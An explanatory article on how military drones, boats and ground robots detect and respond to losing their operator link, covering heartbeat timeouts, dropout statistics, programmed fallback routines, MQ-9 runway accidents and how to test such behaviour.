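# Testing what military drones, vessels and ground robots do when they lose contact with their operators

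## What losing the link means, and what a test has to find out

Operators direct most uncrewed military vehicles (aircraft, boats, submarines and ground robots) from elsewhere over a radio or satellite link. The link can fail because equipment breaks, a hill blocks the signal, an enemy jams it, or the mission takes the vehicle where radio does not reach. The vehicle then acts on rules and software already on board. A vehicle has *lost link* when its operator has been unable to command it, or to receive its data, for longer than a set time. The programmed actions that follow, such as holding position, continuing, returning or landing, make up the *lost-link routine*. Nobody can correct the vehicle while the routine runs, so testers have to gather most of the useful evidence about its behaviour before the mission starts.

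### The chain between operator and vehicle

The link to an MQ-9 Reaper, an armed American aircraft with a 20-metre wingspan, has many parts. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020), a pilot and a sensor operator work from a ground control station. One crew, at the forward airfield, handles take-off and landing through an antenna with a clear line of sight to the aircraft. Another crew, in the continental United States, flies the rest of the mission by satellite. That arrangement has been changing. In *MQ-9 Reaper*, a fact sheet from the Air Force's Air Combat Command, the US-based crew controls the entire mission beyond line of sight. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper*, automatic take-off and landing means the aircraft no longer needs airfields with a line-of-sight station. A satellite dropout can therefore now coincide with a landing, and software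 on board has to cope with it.

On a satellite mission, a command travels from the control station through ground networks, up to the satellite and down to the aircraft. The aircraft sends its position, condition and video back along the same path. David Thirtyacre, a retired Air Force colonel, gives the one-way delay as 0.25 to 1.0 seconds in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* ("C2" is command and control). Distance alone accounts for the lower figure if the satellite is in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, because a radio signal takes about 0.24 seconds to get there and back down.

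Some of these parts work in series and some in parallel, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil flying, pointed out in the *Report of the Director on the Activities of the Radiocommunication Sector* (2023) of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. If four components in series each work 99.9 per cent of the time and fail independently, the link works 99.6 per cent of the time, which means almost six minutes of outage a day. Two parallel paths that each work only 99 per cent of the time give 99.99 per cent between them, but only if they fail independently. Two radios do not fail independently if they share an antenna or are within range of the same jammer.

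The *uplink* is the signal that carries commands to the vehicle, and the *downlink* is the signal that brings back its data and video. Either can fail alone. *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2020) points out that in US civil airspace the failure of either one counts as lost link. But the two failures leave people in quite different positions.

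When only the uplink fails, the operator may have perfect live video of a vehicle that no longer responds. When only the downlink fails, the vehicle still receives commands, but the operator has to steer without any data from it. The vehicle may not detect the fault unless its software also checks that the control station is receiving its data. Under the civil operating rules that ICAO reported to the ITU, a pilot who finds the service too poor to manage the flight must start the lost-link state deliberately. When both directions fail, no commands reach the vehicle and no data reaches the operator.

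*Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures* (Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues), a NASA study, simulated large drones flying into a busy Texas airport and treated total, permanent loss of the link as the worst case. That is probably the worst case for air traffic controllers, who have to move all other aircraft out of the way, but a partly working link seems harder for the software that has to recognise the loss.

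### Loss, delay and dropouts

A link can also be useless while it still carries a signal. ICAO's *Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), a set of civil standards applicable from 26 November 2026, defines an interruption as a period when the link is temporarily unavailable, discontinuous or too slow, or has "inadequate integrity" (the data that arrive cannot be trusted). An interruption becomes a lost link when it outlasts a set decision time, which the next section covers. Both definitions depend on whether the remote pilot can manage the flight safely and in time. These standards do not govern air forces, but the distinctions apply equally to military aircraft.

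Sakakeeny and colleagues compare losing the link to losing a phone call on a train entering a tunnel. The sound breaks up but scraps of speech still get through, then conversation becomes impossible, and only later does the call drop. Engineers have to choose the point at which the link counts as lost, and any choice will be too early for some failures and too late for others.

*Latency* is the delay between sending a command or data and its arrival. Thirtyacre measured its effect on 29 fighter pilots in 348 simulated dogfights, at high and low starting speeds and with six levels of round-trip delay. He scored each fight from −1 (directly in front of the opponent) to 1 (directly behind and pointing at it). In the high-speed fights, a delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the score by about 0.4. Pilots rolled past the angle they wanted, and from 0.75 seconds upwards they also had trouble holding their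 speed. High-speed scores barely differed between delays of 0.5 and 1.0 seconds, while low-speed scores fell steadily as the delay grew.

Dogfighting is one of the least forgiving tasks, so we can't assume the effect would be the same size in a surveillance flight. The result still matters for testing because the pilots in these fights were losing control of their aircraft even though the link never failed and every command arrived. A lost-link routine that starts only when the signal stops would not have started.

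An *intermittent link*, one that drops and returns repeatedly, causes a different problem. Suppose a vehicle declares a loss after 30 seconds of silence, and the link fails for 20 seconds out of every 25. The vehicle never declares a loss, although its operator has command for only a fifth of the time. With a threshold under 20 seconds, the same link would make the vehicle start and stop its lost-link routine more than twice a minute. A test that switches the link off once and leaves it off covers neither case.

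### Vehicles that work out of contact

For most aircraft, contact is the normal condition and silence is a fault. The civil rules in the ITU document go as far as forbidding a flight to start unless the pilot expects the link to last for all of it. Undersea vehicles cannot meet a condition like that, because seawater absorbs radio waves. Wi-Fi and similar signals fade within a few centimetres, according to *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (2025). *Hierarchical Edge Computing in SAGSIN* (2026), a paper on networks that join sea, air and space, allows radio and light tens of metres. (Frequency probably explains much of the gap: lower radio frequencies penetrate further.)

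Sound travels much further, and undersea vehicles mostly rely on it. *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026) gives acoustic links a range of up to 20 kilometres. Sound travels at about 1.5 kilometres a second in water, so a command takes about 13 seconds to cover that distance, and the reply takes another 13. Acoustic links also carry little data. *Hierarchical Edge Computing in SAGSIN* gives a rate of 1 to 10 kilobits a second, so a one-megabyte photograph takes at least 13 minutes to send. The small research vehicles in *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* managed only 30 bytes every four seconds, and the only command their operator could send during a mission was to abort it.

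Operators can't practically steer a vehicle by hand over such a link. They can steer one on a long cable, but it has to stay near whatever holds the other end. Designers have long made vehicles without cables do more for themselves, and the National Academies' *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) noted that making more decisions on board also reduces a vehicle's need to communicate. So silence from an undersea vehicle is usually no evidence of trouble unless the vehicle has missed an agreed time for its next contact.

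### What each kind of vehicle can do when commands stop

How much a vehicle can do alone depends on who, or what, was selecting its actions before the link failed.

An operator steering by hand controls every turn and change of speed. If the link is lost, the vehicle has only its last command to follow, unless its designers have given it a fallback. A ground robot can cut its motors and wait, but an aeroplane cannot stop in the air and needs at least an autopilot to keep it flying level. For this reason, even a hand-flown aircraft normally carries a stored routine for losing the link.

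A vehicle on a stored route follows pre-programmed instructions, so losing contact barely affects it. Existing undersea vehicles mostly work this way and adapt little to their surroundings, according to *NemeSys* (2025). Problems arise when conditions differ from those the instructions assumed, or when the operator wants to cancel the task and can't. The instructions are also limited by what the vehicle is able to do. The *Final ARC Recommendations Report* (2019), from an advisory committee to the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes trials of arrivals with two sorts of aircraft. Those able to land automatically held at a set point for a fixed time after losing the link, then flew an approach and landed. Those without automatic landing went to the point and held there until somebody solved the problem, which an aircraft can do only while its fuel lasts.

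Other vehicles choose actions that no one has scripted in detail. In *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2026), undersea vehicles detected that they had lost their acoustic link and moved to positions that restored it. This behaviour is useful but harder to test than a scripted response. A tester can compare a scripted vehicle's track with its stored route, but when software picks the position, the tester has to judge whether every position it might pick is acceptable.

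These describe what a vehicle is doing at a given moment, and one machine may move between them. A pilot may steer an aircraft by hand until the link fails, after which it follows a stored route home. The amount of decision-making that a vehicle takes over, or gives up, at that moment is its *fallback autonomy level*. A higher level is not always safer. A robot that stops dead gives up nearly all decision-making, and in an empty field that may be the best outcome available.

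### Five questions for a test

Sakakeeny and colleagues describe the loss of a link as a sequence: the link degrades, the system declares a loss, the aircraft usually continues on its route for a while, it begins a further manoeuvre, the link returns, and some time later normal operation resumes. Each step can go wrong on its own, so a test has to answer five separate questions.

1. **Does the vehicle detect the loss?** It can miss a real one or declare a false one. Delay and dropouts make both errors more likely.

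2. **Does it select the right action?** The answer changes with the *mission phase*, the distinct part of the mission (take-off, transit, task, return, landing) in which the link fails. Sakakeeny and colleagues want routines that are predictable to controllers and other pilots, robust across many situations, and survivable, in that the aircraft lands safely even if the weather changes. These aims pull against each other, since a fixed route is the easiest to predict and the first to fail when a storm sits on it. Controllers consulted for earlier FAA research, which Thompson and colleagues summarise, cared most about predictability: they wanted to know where the aircraft would go and how soon it would turn. Over hostile territory the same quality has a cost, because an enemy can learn the route too.

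3. **Does it carry the action out?** A correct decision to return home is worth little if the vehicle cannot find home. In 2011 the trade site UAS Vision summarised an Air Force Scientific Advisory Board study that listed jamming of satellite navigation alongside jamming of control links. A trial that cuts the link but leaves navigation untouched may be testing the easy version of the problem.

4. **Does it stay within its intended limits?** These are the area, time, speed, targets and actions to which its operators mean to confine it. A vehicle can detect the loss, correctly select a return, fly it accurately, and cross a border on the way.

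5. **Does it take orders properly when contact returns?** Old commands may still be waiting in the system, or two control stations may both try to take charge. The NASA simulation assumed that the link never came back, so its results have no bearing on this question.

Official definitions can hide how much is at stake in the middle three. The FAA's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2026) defines lost link as a loss of control after which the aircraft "will perform a predictable or planned maneuver". If the pilot has no control and the aircraft does something unpredictable or unplanned, the FAA calls it a *flyaway*. Both can begin with the same broken link, so a test has to establish whether the planned manoeuvre will in fact happen.

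### Kinds of test, and what one success is worth

Armed forces run two kinds of test. In a *developmental test*, engineers look for faults in order to fix them. They can cut the uplink at a chosen second, log every message on board, change the software and run the case again. Deliberately cutting, delaying or interrupting a link is called *link-loss injection*. The purpose of an *operational test* is to judge whether the system is fit for service when typical users operate it in realistic conditions. Marine Technology News' *Subsea Defense* shows one such test, in which sailors handle lines as a crane moves Knifefish, a mine-hunting undersea vehicle, while the US Navy's independent test force observes. A routine can pass the developmental test but fail the operational one if the software does exactly what its specification requires but a tired crew misreads the display and believes the vehicle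 is still under manual control.

A single success is weak evidence in either kind of test. If a routine fails in some fraction *p* of link losses and trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A routine that fails half the time therefore has an even chance of passing a single trial. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, testers need 299 trials without a failure, the smallest number that brings 0.99ⁿ under 0.05. If one trial fails, they need 473 in total. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, they need 2,995 trials without a failure.

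Ordinary service is a slow way to collect evidence of how a vehicle behaves after losing its link. ICAO told the ITU that it expects lost links "only rarely" in civil flying. If one flight in 100 lost its link, and the lost-link routine failed in one loss out of 50, a fleet would fly an average of 5,000 missions for each failure. Thousands of uneventful flights would mostly show how reliable the link is, so testers use injection, which means causing link losses deliberately, to gather evidence about the routine.

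The arithmetic also assumes that the trials resemble future link losses. Five mission phases and five link conditions (no uplink, no downlink, no link in either direction, delay, dropouts) make 25 combinations, of which a demonstration covers one, and that is before varying the weather, terrain or satellite navigation. Running 299 trials of each combination would take 7,475 trials, more than any programme is likely to be able to run live. Most would therefore have to be simulated, with live trials to check that the simulated link fails in the ways a real one does.

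## How a vehicle decides that the link is lost

A vehicle cannot directly detect that its link has failed. Its software can only register that messages have stopped arriving, which could mean that a hill is blocking the signal or that the operator has nothing to send. To rule out the second explanation, each end of the link sends the other a short "still here" message, called a *heartbeat*, at regular intervals, even when it has nothing else to send.

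### From heartbeat to declaration

Many small drones exchange heartbeats in a message format called MAVLink. According to MAVLink's *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol*, systems on a radio link typically send one heartbeat a second and treat the other end as disconnected after missing four or five. The receiving software counts missed heartbeats and resets the count to zero whenever a heartbeat arrives. When the count reaches its limit, the *timeout* has run out and the software declares the link lost.

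The interval between heartbeats can vary. In *Constellation* (2026), a control system for laboratory experiments, each heartbeat includes the time the next one is due, so a sender can send heartbeats less often on a busy network without setting off a false alarm. This would also suit an undersea vehicle that makes contact only at agreed times.

A heartbeat proves only that whatever sent it is still running. MAVLink's guidance is not to send heartbeats from a part of the program that has no information about the rest, because they would continue after the flight software had failed. A simple count of missed heartbeats also doesn't detect delay. If heartbeats are sent every second and each arrives three seconds late, one still arrives every second and the count stays at zero. The receiver can detect the delay only if the sender puts the time in each message.

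The number of missed heartbeats that should count as a loss depends on how many the link drops in normal use. *Dynamic Tuning of Election Parameters for Timely Leader Failover* (2025) gives a rule for clusters of computers, which similarly have to decide when their lead computer has failed. If each heartbeat has a chance *p* of going missing, the chance that at least one out of *K* arrives is 1 − *p*ᴷ. To make that chance 99.999 per cent, the timeout must cover five heartbeats on a link that drops a tenth of them, and 17 on a link that drops half. At one heartbeat a second, a vehicle with a limit of five missed heartbeats in a row would falsely declare the link lost about every 31 hours on the first link and about once a minute on the second.

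Mobile phone networks add a second stage. *Mobility Support for Cellular Connected Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Euler, Maattanen and colleagues, 2018) describes how a drone on such a network measures signal quality and starts a timer after a set number of consecutive bad readings. The drone declares failure only if the timer runs out before the signal recovers. ICAO's civil standards have a similar middle stage, the *decision state*, which covers an interruption that has not yet outlasted the decision time. The definition ties the decision time to the airspace and the operating conditions, and gives no number of seconds.

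### A stricter rule for restoration

The software also needs a rule for cancelling the declaration that the link is lost. The simplest rule, cancelling it when any heartbeat arrives, works badly on a poor link. If heartbeats are sent once a second and nine out of ten go missing, one still arrives every ten seconds on average. Each arrival would cancel the declaration even though the operator could barely steer. It would also restart the timeout, leaving the vehicle without effective command until the timeout ran out again.

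For this reason designers usually require more than a single message as evidence of recovery. *DesCert* (2022), a work on designing software for certification, describes a drone design that counts the link as lost after three seconds without a heartbeat and as restored only after five seconds of unbroken contact. The design also has a strike counter, which presumably goes up with each loss. At three strikes the aircraft treats the link as unreliable, returns to its launch point and ends the mission. The counter handles a link that repeatedly fails and fully recovers, a pattern that neither time threshold can detect.

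Thresholds for signal quality can differ in the same way. In the phone networks that Euler and colleagues simulated, a reading counts as bad below −8 decibels, but to count as recovered the signal has to reach −6 decibels, which is about 1.6 times stronger relative to interference and noise. Engineers call this gap between thresholds *hysteresis*. With a single threshold, small fluctuations in a signal near it would keep switching the state back and forth.

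The stricter rule delays the return of control. At one heartbeat a second, five in a row take about seven seconds to arrive on a link that drops a tenth of them, and about a minute on a link that drops half. (What the vehicle should do with commands that arrive during that wait is a question for the later section on restoration.)

### When vehicle and operator disagree

Each end counts only the heartbeats it receives, so one end can register a lost link while the other registers a healthy one. If the uplink fails, the vehicle stops receiving heartbeats from the control station and declares a loss. The station still receives the vehicle's heartbeats, and a display based on those alone will show a healthy link. The operator may find out only when a command has no effect or the flight mode on the screen changes. MAVLink also allows a component that detects nothing at the other end to stop sending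 everything except heartbeats, so a broken uplink may stop the other data on a working downlink.

If only the downlink fails, the station declares the link lost but the vehicle does not. The operator may then expect the vehicle to return home, and may warn other people that it will, when it is in fact continuing its task.

If each heartbeat reports when its sender last received one from the other end, both ends can detect a failure in one direction. When both directions fail, each end must rely on its own timeout. If the vehicle's timeout is 10 seconds and the station's is 30, the vehicle will treat the link as lost about 20 seconds before the station does, even though it failed for both at the same moment.

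The civil standards, as adopted in the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Aeronautical Telecommunications, Vol VI* (2025), require an indication to the pilot when the link is established, interrupted, lost or terminated. An indicator that monitors only the downlink cannot meet that requirement when the uplink fails.

### Choosing the timeout

A longer timeout keeps the vehicle from reacting to dropouts that would have ended by themselves, but it also leaves the vehicle without command for longer. Waiting is riskiest when somebody is steering by hand. The manual for PX4, an open-source autopilot, recommends a short timeout in that case because the vehicle keeps following the last stick position until the timeout runs out (PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*).

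A simple model puts numbers on the trade-off. Suppose dropouts arrive at a rate *r* and their lengths follow an exponential distribution with mean *m*, so that short ones are common and long ones rare. The share that outlasts a timeout *T* is exp(−*T*/*m*), and needless triggers therefore occur at a rate of

*r* × exp(−*T*/*m*).

Suppose a link has 30 dropouts an hour with a mean length of 4 seconds. A timeout of 10 seconds gives about 2.5 needless triggers an hour. A timeout of 30 seconds gives about one in 60 hours, but an aircraft flying at 60 metres a second then covers 1.8 kilometres before it reacts. With these figures, every 9 seconds added to the timeout cuts needless triggers about tenfold. The result is very sensitive to the mean length *m*, though. If *m* is 8 seconds, the 30-second timeout gives a needless trigger about every 85 minutes.

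Designers can avoid part of the trade-off by using two waits. PX4 has a short timeout after which the vehicle holds its position or circles, followed by a separate delay before it does anything more drastic. Its manual suggests a longer delay on long-range flights, where the link may come and go. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function*, part of the manual for another open-source autopilot, likewise describes a short and a long timeout with a separate action for each. A cheap, reversible action can then start early while the costly one waits. (The choice of actions is the subject of the next section.)

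Settings vary widely. The *DesCert* design waits 3 seconds, while *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, from the drone manufacturer DeltaQuad's manual, gives a default of 60 seconds before the aircraft returns. A long wait probably does little harm when an aircraft is following a stored route, because it needs no steering in the meantime.

### Dropouts that come in clusters

The formula assumes that dropouts occur independently and that a single distribution describes their lengths. Real dropouts tend to cluster because their causes persist. An aircraft that flies behind a ridge or within range of a jammer stays there for a while.

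Euler and colleagues found in simulations that a drone's signal depended on where it was. A drone flying at 30 kilometres an hour crossed a gap in a phone mast's coverage and lost 10 decibels of signal, nine-tenths of its power, within about 8 metres. In a rural network, drones at a height of 100 metres encountered regions of poor signal, and between 40 and 60 per cent of their attempts to switch masts failed. The simulated masts were identical and stood in a regular grid, which may have exaggerated the effect at that height, but the researchers expected such regions in real networks too. Military links use different equipment, so these percentages don't apply to them, but their signal probably also depends on location.

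Engineers usually represent clustered dropouts with the Gilbert–Elliott model, in which the link is in either a good state or a bad state, each with its own pattern of dropouts. In each second, the link has a small chance *a* of going from good to bad, and a chance *b* of going from bad to good. Bad spells therefore last 1/*b* seconds on average, and the link spends a fraction *a*/(*a* + *b*) of its time in them.

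Suppose that good spells last 54 minutes on average and bad spells 6 minutes, and that dropouts arrive every two minutes in both. In the good state they last 2 seconds on average, and in the bad state 22 seconds. Overall there are still 30 dropouts an hour with a mean of 4 seconds, exactly as in the earlier example. The needless triggers come out very differently:

| Timeout | Distance covered at 60 m/s | Needless triggers, simple formula | Needless triggers, two-state model |
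|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.6 km | 2.5 an hour | 2.1 an hour |
| 20 s | 1.2 km | 1 in 5 hours | 1.2 an hour |
| 30 s | 1.8 km | 1 in 60 hours | 1 in 1.3 hours |

The simple formula is roughly right for a 10-second timeout but wrong by a factor of about 46 for a 30-second one. At 30 seconds, nearly all the triggers come from the bad spells, and extending the timeout does much less to prevent those. Like the formula, the rule for choosing *K* fails because it assumes that each heartbeat goes missing independently of the last.

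### How long to wait before turning

An aircraft can delay its first manoeuvre after declaring the link lost. In shared airspace, the delay gives air traffic controllers time to clear a path, and two studies have tried to determine how much time they need.

Thompson and colleagues ran their simulation for the FAA with ten working controllers, who handled high-altitude traffic in airspace based on the Oakland control centre's. Each controller worked 14 scenarios of about half an hour. Twelve covered every combination of the delay between the aircraft's lost-link signal and the controller receiving its new route (1 or 4 minutes), the delay between the controller receiving the route and the aircraft's first turn (2 or 4 minutes), and the way the route was delivered (automatically on screen, on paper, or by voice from the drone's pilot). In one of the remaining two scenarios, the aircraft lost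 its link but kept to its flight plan, and in the other, no link failed.

The researchers advised giving controllers the information within 2 minutes and having the aircraft wait at least 4 minutes after the route is delivered before turning. The evidence for the 4-minute wait is stronger than for the 2-minute limit. Controllers took an average of 63 seconds to enter the new route in their computers when it arrived automatically, 110 seconds when it came on paper and 228 seconds when the pilot read it out. With a 2-minute wait, many aircraft turned before the controller had finished. Nearly all entries were complete within 7 minutes, so 4 minutes may be too short in heavy traffic or without automation.

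Nobody tested the first figure, a 2-minute wait for information. Controllers preferred 1 minute to 4, though elsewhere the researchers call a wait of up to 4 minutes acceptable. Safety ratings were mixed, with controllers rating overall safety slightly lower with the longer wait before the turn, but their handling of the lost link itself slightly safer.

The other study, *Unmanned Aircraft System Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* (Dean, Lubkowski and colleagues, 2012), examined whether a controller would notice the lost link in time and, separately, how much extra work it would cause. A graduate team at George Mason University built a Monte Carlo model, which repeatedly draws random values, for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. The team took controllers' reaction times to a flashing radar label from an earlier MITRE experiment and fitted a Weibull curve to them, with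 a shape of 1.14, a scale of 56.7 seconds and a minimum of 3 seconds. In the model, the aircraft made its first manoeuvre 180 seconds after it began to signal the loss. Over 200,000 trials, the controller took 57 seconds on average to notice, and in 2.6 per cent of trials noticed only after the manoeuvre had begun. Applying the same curve to other waits, the controller would notice too late in about 10 per cent of cases with a 2-minute wait and 0.6 per cent with a 4-minute wait.

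Those percentages depend on rare, very slow reactions, and the team had little data on these. When it replaced the Weibull curve with a normal distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of 30 seconds, the 2.6 per cent fell to practically zero. The model also assumed that the controller already knew what the aircraft would do next, and it left out calls from the pilot. So three minutes may be enough to notice a lost link but not to deal with one, which is the part that Thompson and colleagues measured.

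The team's workload simulation was less informative. Using a MITRE air traffic program, the team compared a drone that still obeyed controllers, one that had lost its link but stayed predictable, and an unpredictable one that needed three times the usual horizontal spacing. The team had expected the fewest manoeuvres in the first case, but the program generated the most there because it uses many small diversions in preference to a few large ones. The team concluded that the number of manoeuvres was hard to interpret as a measure of workload.

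An aircraft that follows the FAA advice in full could fly for up to six minutes between the signal and its first turn, covering 21.6 kilometres at 60 metres a second. The difference between a 10-second and a 30-second timeout hardly matters by comparison. But the advice is based on the needs of civil air traffic controllers, so it doesn't justify a six-minute wait in places without them.

### What a tester should log

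Testers first have to define "lost" in terms of usable command, including a limit on delay. Otherwise they will be checking the heartbeat counter against itself. For each loss they then need:

- the true time at which each direction failed and returned, taken from the equipment that interrupted the link
- the time of the last heartbeat that each end received before the loss
- the time at which each end declared the loss, and later the restoration
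- the time at which the operator noticed.

All of these need a common clock, since a one-second error is a third of a 3-second timeout. ICAO requires Coordinated Universal Time for time-stamping information carried over a civil link, and the same practice would work in a military trial.

A *false declaration* occurs when the vehicle or the station declares the link lost while it is usable or before the timeout has run out. A *missed declaration* occurs when the link stays unusable past the timeout and the vehicle or the station does not declare it lost. Testers should count false declarations per hour of working link and missed declarations as a share of real losses, with separate figures for the vehicle and the station. They should count needless triggers separately from both, because in those cases the software has followed its rule and the timeout may be at fault.

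The log should also include every dropout too short to trigger a response. If testers plot the share of dropouts that last longer than each duration, with the share on a logarithmic scale, an exponential distribution gives a straight line. A curve that falls steeply and then flattens suggests a mixture of good and bad spells, and the simple formula will then make a long timeout look much safer than it is.

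## What the vehicle is programmed to do next

Once the software declares the link lost, it must start an action that nobody can correct. Each available action relies on assumptions that designers and crew made before launch about the vehicle and its surroundings, and each fails differently when one of those assumptions is wrong.

### The routines and what they assume

Holding position is the mildest response. An aeroplane circles, a quadcopter hovers and a boat keeps station while the link has a chance to recover. This assumes the spot is safe, navigation works and there is fuel to spare. The time available for holding is the remaining endurance minus the time needed to fly home and a reserve. An aircraft with five hours of fuel, a three-hour flight home and a one-hour reserve can hold for one hour. If its software doesn't account for this limit, it will circle until it can no longer get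 back. Without working navigation, the circle also drifts with the wind, at 36 kilometres an hour in a wind of 10 metres a second.

Continuing the mission assumes that the plan is still right. It stops being right if friendly troops enter the area or a commander wants to cancel the task, and the vehicle can't detect either. (Legal limits on a vehicle that continues with weapons on board come in a later section.)

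Climbing helps when the ground blocks the signal. The radio horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.1 times the square root of the aircraft's height in metres, so a climb from 100 to 1,000 metres extends it from 41 to 130 kilometres. The aircraft needs clear air above it and must be able to get over any high ground ahead. Climbing doesn't help if the radio is broken, and it may worsen jamming from the ground because it brings more distant transmitters into line of sight.

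Returning home is the usual routine for large military drones, because it brings the aircraft within range of a line-of-sight antenna through which a crew can take over. It also depends on the most conditions: a valid home point, terrain clearance along the route, enough fuel, working navigation and clear airspace. If the crew has left the previous base in the home-point setting, the aircraft will fly there instead. A straight line home may cross a ridge that the outward route avoided. Wind can also make the return flight use more fuel than the outward one. An aircraft that cruises at 60 metres a second and flies out for two hours with a 15-metre-a-second tailwind covers 540 kilometres, but flying back against the same wind takes three hours and 20 minutes.

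A vehicle that diverts to a different landing site needs one that is open and suitably equipped. Sakakeeny and colleagues assumed that an uncrewed cargo aircraft would need the most demanding grade of instrument landing system, since nobody on board can look for the runway. Fort Worth Alliance, the airport in their simulation, had such a system at only one end of one runway. A list of alternative sites stored before take-off won't include later runway closures.

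Landing or stopping on the spot suits quadcopters and ground robots, but it depends on the surface being solid and unoccupied, which is not the case over a lake or on a level crossing.

The last resort is to end the flight deliberately, usually because the aircraft is about to leave its permitted area. This assumes that the ground below is empty and that the aircraft's position estimate is correct. The aircraft needs a parachute or a commanded dive as well as an engine cut, because an aeroplane that glides 15 metres for every metre of height lost can travel another 45 kilometres from 3,000 metres. A false trigger destroys a working aircraft, so the software should require much stronger evidence than a few missed link-check messages.

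### One fault, several answers

Most large vehicles combine several of these routines in a *state machine*, which lists the states the vehicle can be in, the events that move it from one state to another, and the action it takes in each state. The same event can then produce different actions in different mission phases.

The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a crash at Kanoya, Japan, in August 2023 describes the MQ-9's lost-link logic. When the uplink fails, the flight computer waits for a set "arming time" before it starts the lost-link routine. If the aircraft is below a preset altitude, it climbs towards a waypoint on a preset heading, usually the runway's. At that altitude, it begins a stored "emergency mission". If the uplink returns, the logic resets, and a pilot who was flying by hand regains manual control.

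The programmed actions are more abrupt on the runway. At Kanoya, the uplink failed three seconds after touchdown. The software applied full power to go around (take off again for another attempt), and the aircraft was airborne nine seconds after the loss. Later sections cover what went wrong when the link returned. The source for the take-off rule is a public summary that Air Force Special Operations Command (AFSOC) wrote about a different accident.

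| Situation of the MQ-9 | Programmed action | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off roll above 50 knots, no uplink | Continue the take-off | Aircraft is running straight, with enough runway left |
| Hand-flown landing roll at speed, no uplink | Full power, go around | The same |
| Airborne below the preset altitude, no uplink | Climb on the preset heading | No terrain or traffic ahead |
| Preset altitude reached, no uplink | Fly the emergency mission | Route still valid, enough fuel |
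| Uplink returns | Reset; restore manual control if the pilot had it before | Controls on the ground suit what the aircraft is now doing |

Every response in the table starts only when the vehicle loses its uplink, which carries the operator's commands. In a 2016 case, U.S. Air Force investigators found that an MQ-1B, the MQ-9's smaller predecessor, had lost its usable downlink but never started its emergency mission. It kept following commands from a crew whose displays had become unreliable, and it crashed.

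Civil guidance also varies by phase of flight. Sakakeeny and colleagues describe a 2023 document from RTCA, a US standards body, with separate actions for eight phases from preflight to post-flight. An arriving aircraft flies to the last point controllers cleared it to. It then goes directly to the start of its approach, unless it has already joined a published arrival route, which it completes first. Two aircraft that lose their links a minute apart could therefore fly different paths.

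The waiting time also has to depend on the phase of flight. A 2020 working paper for ICAO proposed a decision time of 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles (56 kilometres) of the airport and four minutes elsewhere. Both times are too long for a runway, where an aircraft at 50 knots covers 770 metres in 30 seconds.

### The take-off of 13 June 2021

On 13 June 2021 an MQ-9A from Cannon Air Force Base, New Mexico, was taking off from a base in US Central Command's area. According to AFSOC, the aircraft was pulling to the left and the pilot was steering it back towards the centreline. A crew had powered on another aircraft close to the ground antenna, and interference from it then cut the downlink. The MQ-9A passed 50 knots, no longer detected an uplink, and continued the take-off under its own software. With nobody correcting the pull to the left, it ran off the left side of the runway before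 lifting off, hit a sign, damaged its landing gear and burned. AFSOC put the loss at about $18 million.

The software did what its designers intended. Above a certain speed, stopping can be more dangerous than taking off, and airline pilots follow a similar rule when an engine fails, but they can still steer. The MQ-9 rule was triggered by speed and the absence of an uplink, neither of which shows which way the aircraft is heading. An aircraft that averages 35 metres a second on a heading just 4 degrees off the centreline moves 24 metres sideways in 10 seconds, which takes it from the middle of a 45-metre-wide runway over the edge.

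The board president blamed the crew for failing to coordinate powering on the second aircraft. That explains the interference, but not why losing the link destroyed the aircraft. AFSOC's summary attributes the loss of the downlink to interference but gives no reason for the loss of the uplink, which triggered the software.

A test that cut the uplink at 60 knots with the aircraft running straight would have passed. A phase-by-phase test of the take-off roll should have varied:

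- the speed at the moment of loss, including just below and just above 50 knots
- the aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline, and the steering command in force when the link failed
- the crosswind and the length of runway left
- which direction of the link failed first, and whether it came back for a moment.

An earlier accident, in 2015, shows why the last item belongs there. An MQ-1B's uplink returned briefly and delivered a right-rudder command that sent the aircraft sharply back across the runway. U.S. Air Force investigators judged that a successful autonomous take-off from its new position was "highly unlikely" because it had so little directional control. The landing roll needs the same set of tests. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* describes an MQ-9A that, in September 2020, nine months before the AFSOC accident, lost its uplink after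 landing in Kuwait and began an uncontrolled left turn.

Combining three speeds, five headings, three crosswinds and four patterns of link failure gives 180 cases, which a simulator can easily run. Engineers could then check a few at low speed on a real runway. The aircraft should pass only if it lifts off from the runway or stops on it. A test that checks only whether the take-off logic starts at 50 knots would wrongly pass the flight of 13 June.

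One possible fix is to let the take-off continue only if heading and position are within limits, and otherwise to cut the power and brake. This change needs its own tests, because an aircraft that brakes without proper steering can also leave the runway.

### How much the vehicle may decide alone

The 50-knot rule let the aircraft make a decision that normally belongs to the pilot. For every function on board, designers must choose whether to give the vehicle that kind of authority when it loses contact. A single fallback autonomy level for the whole vehicle is usually too crude, because the vehicle may need less autonomy in its task and more in getting home.

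A vehicle that loses contact should stop doing anything that relied on an operator's judgement as a safeguard, such as searching a new area or approaching an unidentified boat. It can reasonably have more authority to protect itself. An operator may normally choose the route around a storm or the place to land, but an aircraft that is not allowed to make these choices after losing contact will fly into the storm or run out of fuel. Undersea vehicles have this wider authority from the start.

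Widening what a vehicle may do after it loses its link is risky because an enemy can cause the loss. If link loss lets the vehicle take an action that would otherwise need approval, jamming or a false declaration of link loss would let it do so without approval. A sensible rule is that link loss may give the vehicle more ways to avoid harm, but no new places to go or things to act on.

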